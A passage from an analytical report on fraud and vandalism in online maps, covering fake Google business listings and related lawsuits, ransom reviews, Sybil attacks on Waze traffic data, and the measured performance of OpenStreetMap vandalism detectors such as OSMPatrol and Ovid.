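Google introduced video verification in 2018 and later made it a standard option for people adding a business, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Business Profile Video Verification Now When You Add A New Profile*. Google now recommends it to eligible businesses and sometimes requires a second method. Under the rules in Google's *Verify your business with a video recording*, the owner must film at least 30 seconds on a phone, in one unedited take, and cannot upload an older recording. A shop's video must show street signs or neighbouring buildings, a permanent sign with the right name, and something only staff can reach, such as the inside of the till. Later changes to the listing may require a new check.

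These rules address much of what went wrong in 2014 and 2015. Someone who has only a rented mailbox has no till to film, and an employee who would read out a PIN over the phone is less likely to film the kitchen for a stranger. But a plumber who works from home has no shop sign to film, so Google accepts nearby street signs, professional tools and documents such as an invoice or a permit. The check is therefore least demanding for the mobile trades, which were the largest source of abuse in the 2017 study. A video also can't show that a locksmith will charge the price quoted on the phone.

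Google has also put more effort into checking edits, which matter because an abuser who changes the phone number on an established listing gains its reputation. In 2020 Google stopped more than 3 million attempts to verify profiles that belonged to somebody else. *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy* (Leader, 2025) presents AI as a way to catch suspicious edits to profiles. In April 2026 Samantaray announced that Gemini, Google's family of large language models, was screening changes to place names before publication. Samantaray's example was political or social commentary that only a local would recognise, so this check is aimed more at vandals than at fraudsters.

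Samantaray also announced email alerts that let owners review important edits before they go live. This check could be very accurate, because an owner can spot a wrong phone number more reliably than a model can. But it protects only businesses whose owners have verified their listing and stay active. It does not help against invented businesses, because the alerts would go to the fraudster.

### A network that lasted

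A lawsuit filed in May 2026 suggests how well the call-centre model has survived. The United States and the state of Illinois accuse a Chicago-area company, Premium Home Service, of posing as thousands of local repair firms since at least 2018. The Department of Justice alleges more than 15,000 fake profiles on Google Search and Maps. The allegations are unproven but unusually detailed.

According to the *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, the company had more than 7,600 phone numbers in over 250 area codes. Representatives, most of them abroad, answered calls in the name of the invented firm, charged $49 to $149 for a visit or a membership, and promised a technician, often without knowing whether one was available. The company then looked for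 a contractor in the area, but sometimes nobody came. One Texan seeking a refund drove to the address of "Horton Electrical Service" and found a doughnut shop. Another of the firms was supposedly at the fountain in the town square of Woodstock, Illinois.

Fake reviews hid the complaints. A reviewer called "Lance Smith" gave five stars to 29 of the company's invented electrical firms around the country at about the same time, and one reply thanked him as "James". When a real customer posted a warning about a missed appointment, a handful of new five-star reviews appeared above it. The FTC alleges that the fake reviews continued even after it formally demanded information from the company in February 2024. On October 2, 2025, a Google search for an electrician in Lockhart, Florida, still returned one of the alleged fake businesses.

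The Minnesota Attorney General's *Complaint* makes similar allegations about hundreds of listings in that state alone. In *Phantom Fixers*, an earlier report by the Minnesota television station KARE 11, the plumber Jeff Arney says his work fell from 60 billable hours a week to about four after someone hijacked his Google listing. A second listing used his photographs and reviews under a different company name. Some customers who thought they were hiring Arney paid by card, and KARE 11 traced their payments to Premium Home Service. Google corrected the listing after the reporters got in touch, but Arney had lost too much business and closed the firm. A lawyer for Premium Home Service had told a judge at a hearing in an earlier case, over the name of a local roofing company, that his clients were doing "absolutely nothing illegal" and were simply good at getting listed high on Google. The judge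 ordered them to stop impersonating the roofer.

A former call-centre manager gave KARE 11 company records showing more than $79 million in revenue from 2018 to 2023 and over 7,000 listings. That is about $11,000 a listing, or about $5,000 if the Department of Justice's count of 15,000 is more accurate. Wages and contractors had to be paid out of that revenue, but it is still large compared with the price of a mailbox or a video of somebody's toolbox. A check that takes an honest plumber an afternoon will not deter a business that expects to make thousands of dollars by passing it. When Google removes one listing, the call centre still gets calls through the others, so the operation can survive even if each listing is short-lived.

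### Taking the operators to court

Removing listings leaves the operator in business, so Google has also sued. In 2023 it sued a defendant who had allegedly posted more than 350 fraudulent profiles, added over 14,000 fake reviews to them and tried to sell the details of customers who responded, according to Google's *We're taking legal action to stop fake review scams*. The complaint, reproduced in Aaron Hall's *Google Maps Fake Listings & Reviews Lawsuit*, also alleges that profiles were fraudulently verified for businesses that did not exist. If so, other people could pay to get past Google's checks.

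Courts have granted some of what Google asked for. In *Google LLC v. GVerifier Technologies LLC et al* (US District Court for the Southern District of Ohio, 2023), one of the defendants, Infinity GoMarketin, agreed to a permanent ban on any commercial activity involving Google's business profiles. *Injunction Issued Against Website User Accused Of Posting Fake Google Reviews* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that another judge permanently barred a seller of fake reviews from posting them on Google's services. That was a default judgment, given because the seller did not respond to the lawsuit, and the seller may well ignore the injunction too.

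A case from March 2025 reveals more about what Google had been missing. After a Texas business complained that an unlicensed locksmith was impersonating it, Google investigated and found more than 10,000 illegitimate listings, some invented and some hijacked, according to CBS News' *Google finds 10,000 fake listings on Google Maps*. Google then sued a man it accused of creating and selling fake profiles as part of a wider network. Ten thousand is less than a thousandth of the 12 million fake profiles that Google told CBS News it had removed or blocked in 2023. But Google found this network only after a victim complained, so there are probably others that nobody has complained about.

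### What the yearly totals measure

Google reports that in 2025, besides blocking the 79 million edits, it removed over 13 million fake business profiles and blocked or removed 292 million reviews that broke its rules. It published more than a billion reviews that year, so it rejected a little over a fifth of the total.

None of these figures measures how much abuse is left, because the number of fakes Google removes depends on both how many exist and what share it catches. Thirteen million removals could mean that Google caught 90% of 14.4 million fakes or half of 26 million. A rise from one year to the next could come from more fraud, better detection, or a change in what Google counts.

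Google seems to have changed what it counts. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Maps Blocked 292 Million Reviews & Removed 13 Million Fake Profiles* (2026) collects the annual totals in the table's middle column. The last column comes from Google's own statements. Its 2021 figure follows from a post in which Google wrote that it stopped 20 million attempts in 2022, 8 million more than the year before.

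| Year | Fake profiles in the collected totals (millions) | Google's description |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.6 | Nearly 3 million profiles blocked or removed |
| 2021 | 19 | 12 million attempts stopped |
| 2022 | 20 | 20 million attempts stopped; elsewhere, about 11 million profiles removed or blocked |
| 2023 | 12 | About 12 million profiles removed or blocked |
| 2024 | 12 | |
| 2025 | 13 | Over 13 million profiles removed |

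The 2022 figure of 11 million is inferred from Google's statement to CBS News that the 12 million for 2023 was about a million more than the year before. By this later count, fake profiles rose by about 9% in 2023, whereas the middle column shows a 40% fall. The jump from 3.6 million in 2020 to 19 million in 2021 is just as risky to interpret.

Google's figures for 2018 are more informative because they include who found the fakes. Google took down just over 3 million profiles, more than 90% of them before users could see them, so roughly 300,000 had been visible. Users had reported more than 250,000 of the profiles it removed. Since people can hardly report a listing they cannot see, users must have reported most of the visible fakes that Google removed. Its automatic systems were evidently good at blocking fake profiles before they appeared, but Google seems to have depended heavily on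 the public to find those that got through.

### Ransom reviews

Some abusers now make money from real listings without taking them over. In November 2025, one-star reviews complaining of "vile" food and rude service appeared on the Google pages of at least eight Philadelphia restaurants. One restaurant, Provenance, received more than three dozen and fell from 4.8 stars to 3.9 within hours. A man calling himself Alexander, apparently in Pakistan, offered to remove the reviews for $250 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Google removes fake ratings from scammed restaurants, and the owners breathe easier*).

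Small businesses are the easiest to hurt in this way. If a business has $n$ reviews with an average of $r$ stars, then $k$ new one-star reviews change the average to

$$\frac{rn+k}{n+k}.$$

Provenance's rating fell from 4.8 to 3.9 after about 36 fake reviews, which implies that it had only around 120 reviews before the attack. A restaurant with 2,000 reviews would have slipped only to about 4.7, and its owner would have had little reason to pay. The attack also needs a supply of Sybil accounts.

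The reviews stayed up for more than five days after the restaurants flagged them. The Inquirer alerted Google on the Friday and published its article the following Tuesday, and Google removed the reviews within hours of publication. Kay Dean, a private investigator who follows the review industry, told the newspaper that owners have no way to speak to anyone at Google. The delay helps extortionists, because an owner may prefer paying $250 to spending a week with a 3.9-star rating.

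The measures Google announced in April 2026 respond to this kind of attack. When its systems detect a sudden spike of fake reviews on a profile, Google will remove them, stop accepting new reviews for a while, alert the owner and show visitors a notice explaining the pause. The pause also blocks honest customers, but it removes most of the extortionist's leverage, which depends on lowering the rating quickly. Someone who posted two fake reviews a week might not trigger the pause, but would take months to do the damage that Alexander did in an afternoon.

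### Phone numbers in photographs

The newest scheme puts a false phone number on a genuine listing without changing the listed number. *Looking For A Business On Google Maps?* (Williams, 2026) reported in September that scammers were apparently uploading AI-generated pictures to the listings of real businesses, showing the scammers' own phone numbers. Customers who trust the official-looking pictures call the scammers instead of the business. Williams's main source was a search specialist's LinkedIn post about more than 150 suspicious pictures. In May, a user of Google's help forum had described similar pictures posted from several accounts. Nobody has published an estimate of how many callers the pictures diverted.

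Most of the defences Google has built since 2015 do not apply here. The business is real and its owner has passed verification. The phone number in the listing is still correct, so checking for changes to it would not help. Google would have to read the text in each customer's photograph and compare any phone number with the one on file. This is technically easy, but a photograph of a shop window or menu may legitimately show a second number.

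In the meantime, owners have to deal with the pictures themselves. One owner quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Maps Phone Number in Photo Scam* reported a fake image and wrote to Google's support staff, who replied that they were not sure what the problem was and sent solutions to other problems. The owner then uploaded a logo, a cover image and more photographs to try to bury the fake one, but it stayed where it was.

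## Can a map be deceived by fake devices instead of fake edits?

The attacks described so far all left visible content, such as a street name, a listing or a photograph. Traffic maps use data that people contribute without writing anything. Google Maps and Waze, a navigation app that Google bought in 2013, regularly collect location readings from people's phones. When phones on a road move much more slowly than usual, the map colours the road red, and the app may reroute other drivers. An attacker can therefore fake a traffic jam using real or simulated phones that appear to be stuck in one.

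### Fifteen bots and ninety-nine phones

Nimrod Partush, a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, was stuck in a traffic jam with his supervisor when he thought of emptying the road by making Waze show it as already jammed. Two undergraduates, Shir Yadid and Meital Ben Sinai, built the system, and the university announced it in 2014. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues, 2015) describes how the team simulated phones on a computer and fed them false positions. Early attempts failed, partly because Waze compared the reported speeds with those it had previously recorded on the same road. Eventually 15 bots produced a jam, which stayed on the map for about 20 minutes after the bots stopped. Waze then replaced a three-minute route across the campus with a four-minute one.

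Hayadan's *Female students at the Technion carried out a cyber attack on "Waze"* says the jam lasted for hours and made drivers change course. The paper's claims are more modest, and the team kept to the campus to avoid disturbing the public. Waze's vice president for operations replied that the company was looking for ways to prevent such attacks.

The Berlin artist Simon Weckert put 99 real phones running Google Maps in a handcart and pulled it slowly through the city, which turned streets on the map from green to red. According to CarAdvice, he did this in 2019 and published the video in February 2020. He got the idea at a May Day demonstration, where the crowd had unintentionally turned the map red with their phones. In a statement quoted by Carter, a Google spokesperson welcomed such inventive uses of Google Maps and said they help Google improve it.

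Weckert's 99 phones sent genuine readings. All of them were in the street, moving at walking pace, and each had its own SIM card, according to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020). The mistake was to infer 99 slow cars from 99 slow phones. Ben Sinai and colleagues thought the most secure defence was to compare a phone's claimed position with the mobile mast it is using. That check would stop phones simulated on a distant computer, but every phone in Weckert's cart would pass.

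### A thousand ghost riders

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) attacked Waze on a much larger scale in *Ghost Riders*, which extends the group's 2015 paper *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*. They wrote small programs that communicated with Waze's servers as the app did, instead of simulating whole phones. One ordinary server ran 1,000 of these "ghost riders" using 2% of its processor and 11% of its memory, and one script could register 1,000 accounts in a day. Each extra ghost rider cost almost nothing, while a fake locksmith needs a mailbox for each new address.

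The group tested the ghost riders at night on empty roads and stopped if a real user came near. A single slow ghost rider created a jam on each of 18 roads in five American states and British Columbia. A thousand on a Texas highway produced a jam within five minutes, and it lasted the whole hour of the test. Waze rerouted a test user whenever a detour looked faster than the jammed road. Fake jams did not spread to Google Maps, but fake accidents and roadworks did, without any further check.

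On a busy road, ghost riders have to compete with real drivers. From controlled tests with fast and slow groups of simulated cars, the researchers inferred how Waze combined conflicting speeds:

$$S = \frac{N_{\text{maj}}\,S_{\text{maj}} + N_{\text{min}}\,\bar S}{N_{\text{maj}} + N_{\text{min}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{maj}}$ and $N_{\text{min}}$ are the sizes of the larger and smaller groups, $S_{\text{maj}}$ is the larger group's speed, and $\bar S$ is the plain average over all the cars. Suppose three real drivers travel at 30 mph and one fake reports 10 mph. The plain average is 25 mph, but the formula gives 28.75. With three fakes and one real driver, the plain average is 15 mph and the formula gives 11.25. The formula gives more weight to the majority's speed, so it reduces the error when fakes are the minority but increases it when they are the majority.

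Ghost riders could also spy on people, because Waze showed its users the positions of nearby drivers and a ghost rider could request those positions for anywhere in the world. The researchers tested this on their own simulated car, in downtown Los Angeles and on a highway. They followed it to its destination and missed only one or two of the 18 to 20 positions it reported. Waze also disclosed the exact second each account was created, which let the researchers recognise the same driver on later trips.

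When the press covered the story in April 2016, Waze said it had added safeguards and that nobody had carried out such an attack on unwitting users, according to Sophos' *How to prevent snoops from stalking you in Waze with ghost drivers* (2016). The researchers got past the new protection within a day, and later past a text-message check as well. Collecting and disclosing less data helped more. After one update, a typical phone sent nearly ten times less location data. Waze also stopped disclosing account creation times and usernames, which made it very difficult to follow a driver over several trips.

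### Phones that vouch for each other

Wang and colleagues concluded that Waze could not reliably authenticate individual phones, because the attacker controls everything on the phone's side. They proposed looking at which devices had been physically near each other.

1. When two phones appear to be close together, Waze's server asks one to broadcast a random code over Wi-Fi. The other proves that it is nearby by sending the code back to the server. In highway tests this worked 98% of the time within 80 metres and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.
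2. Each success creates a link between the two devices in a graph, and repeated meetings strengthen the link.
3. Waze chooses a few trusted starting points, such as the Wi-Fi networks of hotels or cafés whose locations it knows.
4. An algorithm called SybilRank spreads trust outwards from these points for a few steps, then divides the trust that each device holds by its number of links.
5. Waze examines the devices with the lowest scores. It can give their speed readings less weight and limit their searches for nearby drivers, and lift the restrictions once a new user has met other drivers.

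An attacker can make ghost riders report any number of meetings with each other. But a program on a server cannot pick up a Wi-Fi code on a highway, so ghost riders can connect to real drivers only through a real phone that the attacker carries around.

A small example network has a trusted café, three honest drivers called Ana, Ben and Carla, an attacker's phone and two fake devices. Meetings link the café to Ana and Ben, the three drivers to one another, and Carla to the attacker's phone. The phone is also linked to both fakes, which are linked to each other. All the trust starts at the café. In the first step, half goes to Ana and half to Ben. In the second, Ana and Ben each divide their half equally among their three links, which leaves the café and Carla with a third each and Ana and Ben with a sixth each. The attacker's phone first receives trust in the third step, from Carla, and the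 fakes first receive it in the fourth.

| Device | Links | Trust after four steps | Score (trust per link) | Score if the attacker's phone also meets Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 2 | 22.2% | 11.1% | 7.2% |
| Ana | 3 | 20.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Ben | 3 | 20.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Carla | 3 | 25.9% | 8.6% | 5.8% |
| Attacker's phone | 3 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 4.6% |
| Fake 1 | 2 | 3.7% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
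| Fake 2 | 2 | 3.7% | 1.9% | 2.7% |

A cut-off at 4% would catch the attacker's phone and both fakes. The process has to stop early, because after enough steps every device would have the same score, 1/18 or about 5.6%. The last column shows that if the attacker drives around more and has two further meetings, the attacker's phone scores higher than Ana's and Ben's, although the fakes still come last.

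SybilRank was designed for social networks, and one with tens of millions of users had already adopted it. It assumes that fakes have trouble forming links with real people. That can fail on a social network, where people accept friend requests from strangers with attractive photographs. The assumption is much safer when a link requires two phones to be on the same stretch of road.

### How well the ranking works

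No suitable public data showed which drivers pass each other, so Wang and colleagues simulated 10,000 honest users and added groups of fake ones. They measured the ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake user scores lower than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Fakes | Real phones the attacker uses | AUC |
|---|---|---|
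| 1,000 | 1 | Above 0.983 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | At least 500 | 0.5 |

So hiding a thousand fake devices would take at least 500 real phones that travel around and meet drivers. The group did not expect these exact figures to hold for Waze, because its real graph might differ from city to city.

I doubt Wang and colleagues' further conclusion that the method identifies small groups effectively. An AUC of 0.90 means that, on average, a fake user looks less suspicious than about 1,000 of the 10,000 honest users. Waze would have to restrict roughly that many honest people to catch a typical member of a group of 20, and the Technion team needed only 15 bots.

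Real phones are a bigger problem. Weckert's 99 phones were all real, so they could have earned trust by exchanging Wi-Fi codes with passing drivers. With the graph in place, an attacker has to pay for phones and carry them around, and so can't cheaply deploy thousands of them. But the graph doesn't show whether a real phone's owner is honest, and on a quiet street a few real phones may be enough to mislead the map.

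*ProLoc* (De Viti, Ingo and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar graph to check whether somebody who reports a fire or a protest was really nearby. Phones record the Bluetooth signals of other phones and upload them within minutes. The team tested the system on simulated data and on contacts between 850 real devices over three years. Its main protection is that anyone who falsely claims to have witnessed an unexpected event would need to have prepared a believable false history before it happened. This protection would be much weaker against a fake traffic jam, because the attacker chooses the time and place in advance.

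*A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026) proposes not relying on peers at all, because colluding vehicles can confirm each other's false positions. Instead, trusted roadside equipment signs each vehicle's route. Wang and colleagues had considered depending entirely on trusted equipment but rejected the idea because somebody would have to install or upgrade the equipment over huge areas.

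### Why readings are harder to check than edits

A volunteer can read a new street name, recognise a slur or go and look at the street. A speed reading gives a reviewer nothing comparable. A phone moving at 5 km/h could be in a traffic jam, in a handcart or in a computer program, and the reading would be the same. Only the pattern across many phones is suspicious, and honest crowds produce such patterns too, as the May Day demonstration did. (Ratings clicked by chatbot users are just as bare.)

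Waze could ignore readings that conflict with one another, but *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* explains that an attacker could then disable the service by sending conflicting data. Nobody can check whether a jam was real by visiting the road the next day. In the tests on Waze, though, a fake jam disappeared by itself within half an hour if no more cars came, and within two to five minutes once the combined speed returned to normal.

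To find a better way to judge the overall pattern, Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026) trained a simulated attacker and a detector against each other in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*. The detector's only input was the travel time on each road, and each false alarm carried a fixed penalty so that it would not treat every accident as an attack. On a simplified 24-junction road network of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, it did 14% better than the best alternative. In the paper's overall results, however, a worst-case attack still caused disruption equal to 34% of normal travel time. The simulation also assumed that raising the alarm ended the attack at once. A real operator would have to switch to a trustworthy source, such as past averages or its own road sensors, and might lose track of genuine jams in the meantime.

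Attackers can fake other signals besides speed. *PRADA* (2024) considers fake requests for directions, which make a navigation service plan for nonexistent drivers and reroute real ones. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services*, made real phones miscalculate their own positions by interfering with the radio signals they use. One version of the attack used equipment costing under $50. The meeting graph would help little here, because the phone is real and its owner may be honest.

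Such an attack could also affect other phones later. Liu and Papadimitratos warn that if the phone's owner has agreed to share location data, the provider may use the false positions to train the database it uses to locate other phones. Their defence compares satellite signals with Wi-Fi, mobile masts and the phone's motion sensors, and improved detection accuracy by up to 62% over earlier methods. It assumes that the attacker cannot suppress every genuine signal, so at least one source will conflict with the false ones.

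## How are bad edits to open maps detected, and how well does it work?

Map edits are easier to judge than speed readings, but there are many of them. In the first half of 2012, contributors were already creating about 1.2 million points a day and changing or deleting another 365,000. Most detectors for the project therefore try to pick out the edits that someone should check first.

### Rules and watchlists

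In *Towards Automatic Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap*, Neis, Goetz and Zipf (2012) examined 204 blocks that moderators imposed on contributors between October 2009 and July 2012, and identified 51 cases of vandalised map data among them. New contributors were responsible for 76.4% of these cases, and 43.1% of the cases involved deletions. Other mappers reverted 63% of the vandalism within 24 hours, but the slowest repair took 29 days.

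The team then wrote a program called OSMPatrol, which downloaded the latest changes every minute and scored both the contributor and the edit using hand-written rules. A contributor's reputation ran from 0 for a newcomer to 100% for an expert. Creating points earned up to 20 percentage points, creating lines another 20, and creating more complex objects up to 12. The other 48 came from using 12 common tags, which are labels that mark an object as, for example, a building or a road. OSMPatrol rated a new object as more suspicious if its tags were not among the 1,139 documented on the project's wiki. If an edit changed or deleted an existing object, the score also depended on the previous editor's reputation and the object's age and version number. For changed objects, OSMPatrol also checked whether they had moved more than about 11 metres.

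In a one-week test in August 2012, OSMPatrol flagged about 7 million of 16 million edits, or 44%. To get a list short enough for people to check, the researchers added three filters. Each day these picked out almost 500 contributors who were new or had a reputation below 5%, about 75 who had changed or deleted more than 500 objects in an hour, and about 100 who had moved a point more than 500 metres. The researchers checked at least 30% of these people's edits and found at least one real case of vandalism a day. If the three groups hardly overlapped, that means checking the work of about 200 people a day to find very few cases. The test gives no figure for recall because nobody knows how much vandalism was in the unchecked edits.

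The researchers compared OSMPatrol to a firewall set to raise too many alarms rather than too few, and thought this acceptable because the program only informed people and blocked nothing. They also pointed out that a vandal could easily evade it by moving a shop 15 metres in 15 one-metre edits, none of which would look suspicious.

OSMCha (OSM Changeset Analyzer) flags whole changesets that look suspicious and lists them on a website where volunteers can review them. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Vandalism detection* includes it among a dozen or so similar tools. The page also lists the usual warning signs, such as a new account, many deletions, or edits spread over a wide area, but warns that none of these signs means anything alone. OSMCha leaves the decision to its users, so its effectiveness is limited by how well they review the flagged changesets.

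### Five weeks of checking by hand

In early 2017 Neis examined about 1,200 changesets (his estimate, give or take 200), mostly from new contributors who had deleted objects, invented places or made changes for Pokémon GO. He found these contributors with a web page he had built. He questioned 283 of the changesets in public comments, and 45% of those were related to vandalism. Neis calls it a four-week study, though the dates he gives, January 5 to February 12, cover more than five weeks.

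That comes to about 127 cases, or roughly one for every nine changesets Neis examined. An estimate presented at an OpenStreetMap conference the following year put vandalism at only 0.2% of all changesets. If that is about right, vandalism was some 50 times more common among the changesets he chose to examine than among changesets overall, though most of the ones he examined were not vandalism.

Some of Neis's effort was wasted, because other people had already reverted 24% of the changesets he commented on without mentioning it in the discussion. He wanted better tools partly to stop several reviewers from checking the same edits. Asking contributors about their edits is a good way to tell a confused beginner from a vandal, but 93% of the time the contributor never answered. His comments drew 70 replies, only 20 of them from the person who had made the changes. Many replies offered thanks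 or explained that the writer had not known the edits would go into the live database.

Neis checked about 30 changesets a day. At that pace, more than 2,000 people would be needed to check the 70,000 changes a day that Mapbox was reviewing in 2018, although full-time reviewers would no doubt be faster.

### A detector that did not travel

Machine learning could reduce this workload if a program could learn from examples which edits are bad. *Towards Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap Through a Data Driven Approach* (Truong, Touya and de Runz, 2018) first tries a method that groups similar objects and looks for ones that fit no group, so it needs no labelled examples. The method has trouble where genuine data look strange. Many French buildings appear on OpenStreetMap as several small, oddly shaped pieces, so a small invented building does not stand out among them.

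The same researchers then trained OSMWatchman, a detector that handled only buildings. It was a random forest, which builds many decision trees from different parts of the data and takes a majority vote among them. Its inputs were the building's shape and tags, whether the building stood in water or woodland, how often people had edited it, and its contributor's record.

OSMWatchman's developers had no collection of real vandalism to train it on, so they made their own. They added 178 acts of vandalism to copies of the map for two places in France and two in Germany, which together had about 30,800 buildings. They drew enormous buildings over existing ones, put plausible buildings in empty spaces, and replaced the names of real businesses with smileys. They also invented the vandals and gave most of them poor records. The table shows what share of this vandalism OSMWatchman found.

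| Trained on | Aubervilliers (urban, France) | Stuhr (Germany) | Lannilis (rural, France) | Heilsbronn (rural, Germany) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aubervilliers | 100% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Stuhr | 36% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 97% | 98% | 0% | 0% |

All three versions flagged at most 1% of legitimate buildings, but the version trained on two places missed all 63 acts of vandalism in the other two. Without the information about contributors, that version found one of the 63.

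The researchers think this happened because the inputs mean different things in different places. Buildings are shaped differently in villages and cities, a rural area may have only a few editors, and France has land-registry data that other countries lack. Even in Pantin, next to Aubervilliers, OSMWatchman wrongly flagged buildings with web addresses in their tags, because of the punctuation, and real garden sheds that stood under trees. The scores of 97% and above are also less impressive than they look, because the same people made up the vandalism used for training and testing.

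### Judging mappers by their company

Facebook used OpenStreetMap for its own maps and had the staff to collect real examples of vandalism. According to Facebook's *OSM Name Vandalism Corpus Released* (2021), a lack of labelled data had held back OpenStreetMap research, while Wikipedia researchers had had public collections since 2010. Facebook therefore published a collection of vandalism examples, limited to the names of objects. The candidates came from OSMCha, and Facebook's mapping team picked out the egregious ones by hand (Li and Anderson, *Introducing OpenStreetMap user embeddings*, 2021). The honest examples were a random sample from a copy of the map that had already passed Facebook's checks.

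A user embedding is a list of numbers that represents a contributor, with similar contributors given similar lists. The technique comes from language processing, where a program learns which words are related from the words that appear next to them in sentences. Li and Anderson used sequences of mappers instead of sentences. Two billion sequences were of mappers who had edited the same object one after another, and 30 million were of mappers who had made similar kinds of edits at similar times.

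They used the embeddings to add two inputs to an existing detector. For the first, they grouped similar contributors and gave each group a value based on its members' average number of changesets. The second measures how similar a contributor is to the last five people who edited the same object. For example, if five local cyclists have maintained a path and someone who normally edits shop names on another continent renames it, the similarity will be low.

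The new inputs improved the detector's AUC, the measure Wang and colleagues used to rank devices, by 1.3%. Li and Anderson do not give the AUC itself, but an AUC of 0.90, for example, would have risen to about 0.91. The grouping was the second most useful of the detector's 49 inputs, but it may partly be another measure of experience, because its value depends on how active a group is. The similarity score was available for only 64% of edits, since a new object has no previous editors. The gain was still enough for Facebook to put the new detector into service.

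### Ovid

Tempelmeier and Demidova (2022), in *Attention-Based Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap*, tested their own detector, Ovid, against several older ones on real vandalism of many kinds. Ovid is a neural network that classifies whole changesets, using information about three things:

- **The changeset.** How many objects it creates, changes and deletes, how large an area it covers, which editing program the contributor used, whether they used aerial photographs, and how long their comment is.
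- **The user.** When they opened the account, in how many weeks they have been active, how much they have created, changed and deleted, and how many of the 12 commonest tags they have used.
- **Each edit.** What sort of object it affects, how many people edited that object before, how long ago the last change was, how many of its tags are standard ones, and whether its name has changed.

A changeset can contain one bad edit among many harmless ones, as when a new account adds nine park benches and renames a city. Ovid uses attention, a technique also used in modern language models, to weight each edit based on the user and the changeset. In this example, it could learn to give the renaming most of the weight, whereas a plain average would mostly reflect the benches. It then combines the weighted edits with the information about the user and the changeset into a single probability, and flags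 the changeset if this is above 50%.

Ovid has two weaknesses that matter for the attacks on OpenStreetMap described earlier. First, it ignores the individual edits in a changeset that exceeds a set number of edits (10, 20 or 30 in the tests), so it would classify the work of a script that moves thousands of points using only the account, the size of the changeset and similar general information. Second, it records that a name has changed but doesn't use the new name, so replacing "New York" with a slur looks the same as correcting a spelling mistake.

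To get labels, Tempelmeier and Demidova searched the map's history from 2014 to 2019 for reverts whose comments mentioned vandalism, then identified the changesets those reverts had repaired. They added an equal number of other changesets at random, for a total of 18,276, and kept 20% for testing. No contributor appeared in both the training and the test data. They ran a second test on 2,018 changesets, about half of which volunteers had identified in 2018 as vandalism, spam or forbidden imports.

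The table gives precision, recall and F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

WDVD is a detector for Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database of facts. Tempelmeier and Demidova adapted it to maps. GloVe+CNN, which came from the OpenStreetMap community, turns each changeset into something like a sentence and analyses the words. The last row is the calculated score for flagging every changeset.

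| Detector | Reverts: precision | Recall | F1 | Volunteers' list: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSMPatrol | 53.9% | 96.3% | 69.2% | 52.2% | 91.8% | 66.6% |
| OSMWatchman | 77.6% | 70.7% | 74.0% | 57.8% | 32.1% | 41.3% |
| WDVD | 81.5% | 64.8% | 72.2% | 74.9% | 47.0% | 57.7% |
| GloVe+CNN | 81.5% | 72.9% | 77.0% | 82.2% | 19.6% | 31.7% |
| Ovid | 80.4% | 83.0% | 81.7% | 69.9% | 70.8% | 70.3% |
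| Flagging everything | 50.0% | 100% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 100% | 66.7% |

Tempelmeier and Demidova report that Ovid improves F1 by an average of 8.14 percentage points over OSMPatrol, which came second. OSMPatrol ranked that high only because it flagged nearly everything, which raises F1 when half the test set is vandalism. On the volunteers' list, Ovid itself beats flagging everything by less than four points. Its 4.7-point lead over GloVe+CNN on the reverts, which *Ovid* (Tempelmeier and Demidova, 2021) had reported a year earlier, is more informative. Its accuracy, the share of changesets it classified correctly, is also more informative. It averaged 75.75% over the two tests, 5.41 points more than WDVD, whereas flagging everything would score 50%. Ovid is therefore moderately better than its predecessors, but its precision would be far lower on the live map, where vandalism is rare.

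With a threshold stricter than 50%, Ovid's precision rose to 97% on the reverts and 92% on the volunteers' list, but it found only 20% of the vandalism. Tempelmeier and Demidova suggest that a strict threshold could be used to block changesets automatically, and a looser one to flag changesets for people to check.

They also removed parts of Ovid to see what each contributed. Without the information about users, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 72.3% on the reverts and from 70.1% to 54.5% on the volunteers' list, which is little better than chance. Removing the individual edits lowered accuracy by less than three points on the reverts and raised it slightly on the volunteers' list. So Ovid depends heavily on who is editing. This makes it harder for vandals to avoid detection, because they would have to keep an account active for a long time to look experienced. But it also puts honest newcomers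 under suspicion, and would make it easy to miss an established contributor who turns to vandalism, as the Android vandal on Google's Map Maker did.

### What past reverts leave out

Ovid was trained on vandalism that somebody had noticed, reverted and labeled as vandalism. An undetected reversal of a one-way street would appear in its training data, if at all, as an honest edit. Tempelmeier and Demidova expect few such errors because vandalism is rare, and the labels are probably good enough for training. But the recall of 83%, like Google's figures for fake listings, leaves out whatever nobody caught, which is where a detector would be most useful.

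Block records are an even narrower source of examples. Neis, Goetz and Zipf found 51 cases in them, or about one every 20 days. Their week-long test of OSMPatrol a few weeks later found at least one a day. If that week was typical, at most one case in 20 had led to a block. Facebook's collection has a similar gap, because only edits that OSMCha flagged could become candidates.

The way people collect examples of vandalism can matter as much as geography. Both of Ovid's tests used real changesets from around the world and from the same years, but GloVe+CNN's recall was 73% on one and 20% on the other. One test took its vandalism from reverts and the other from a volunteers' list, and the two sources contain different sorts. A typical bad changeset has ten edits among the reverts and four on the list, which also includes spam and forbidden imports.

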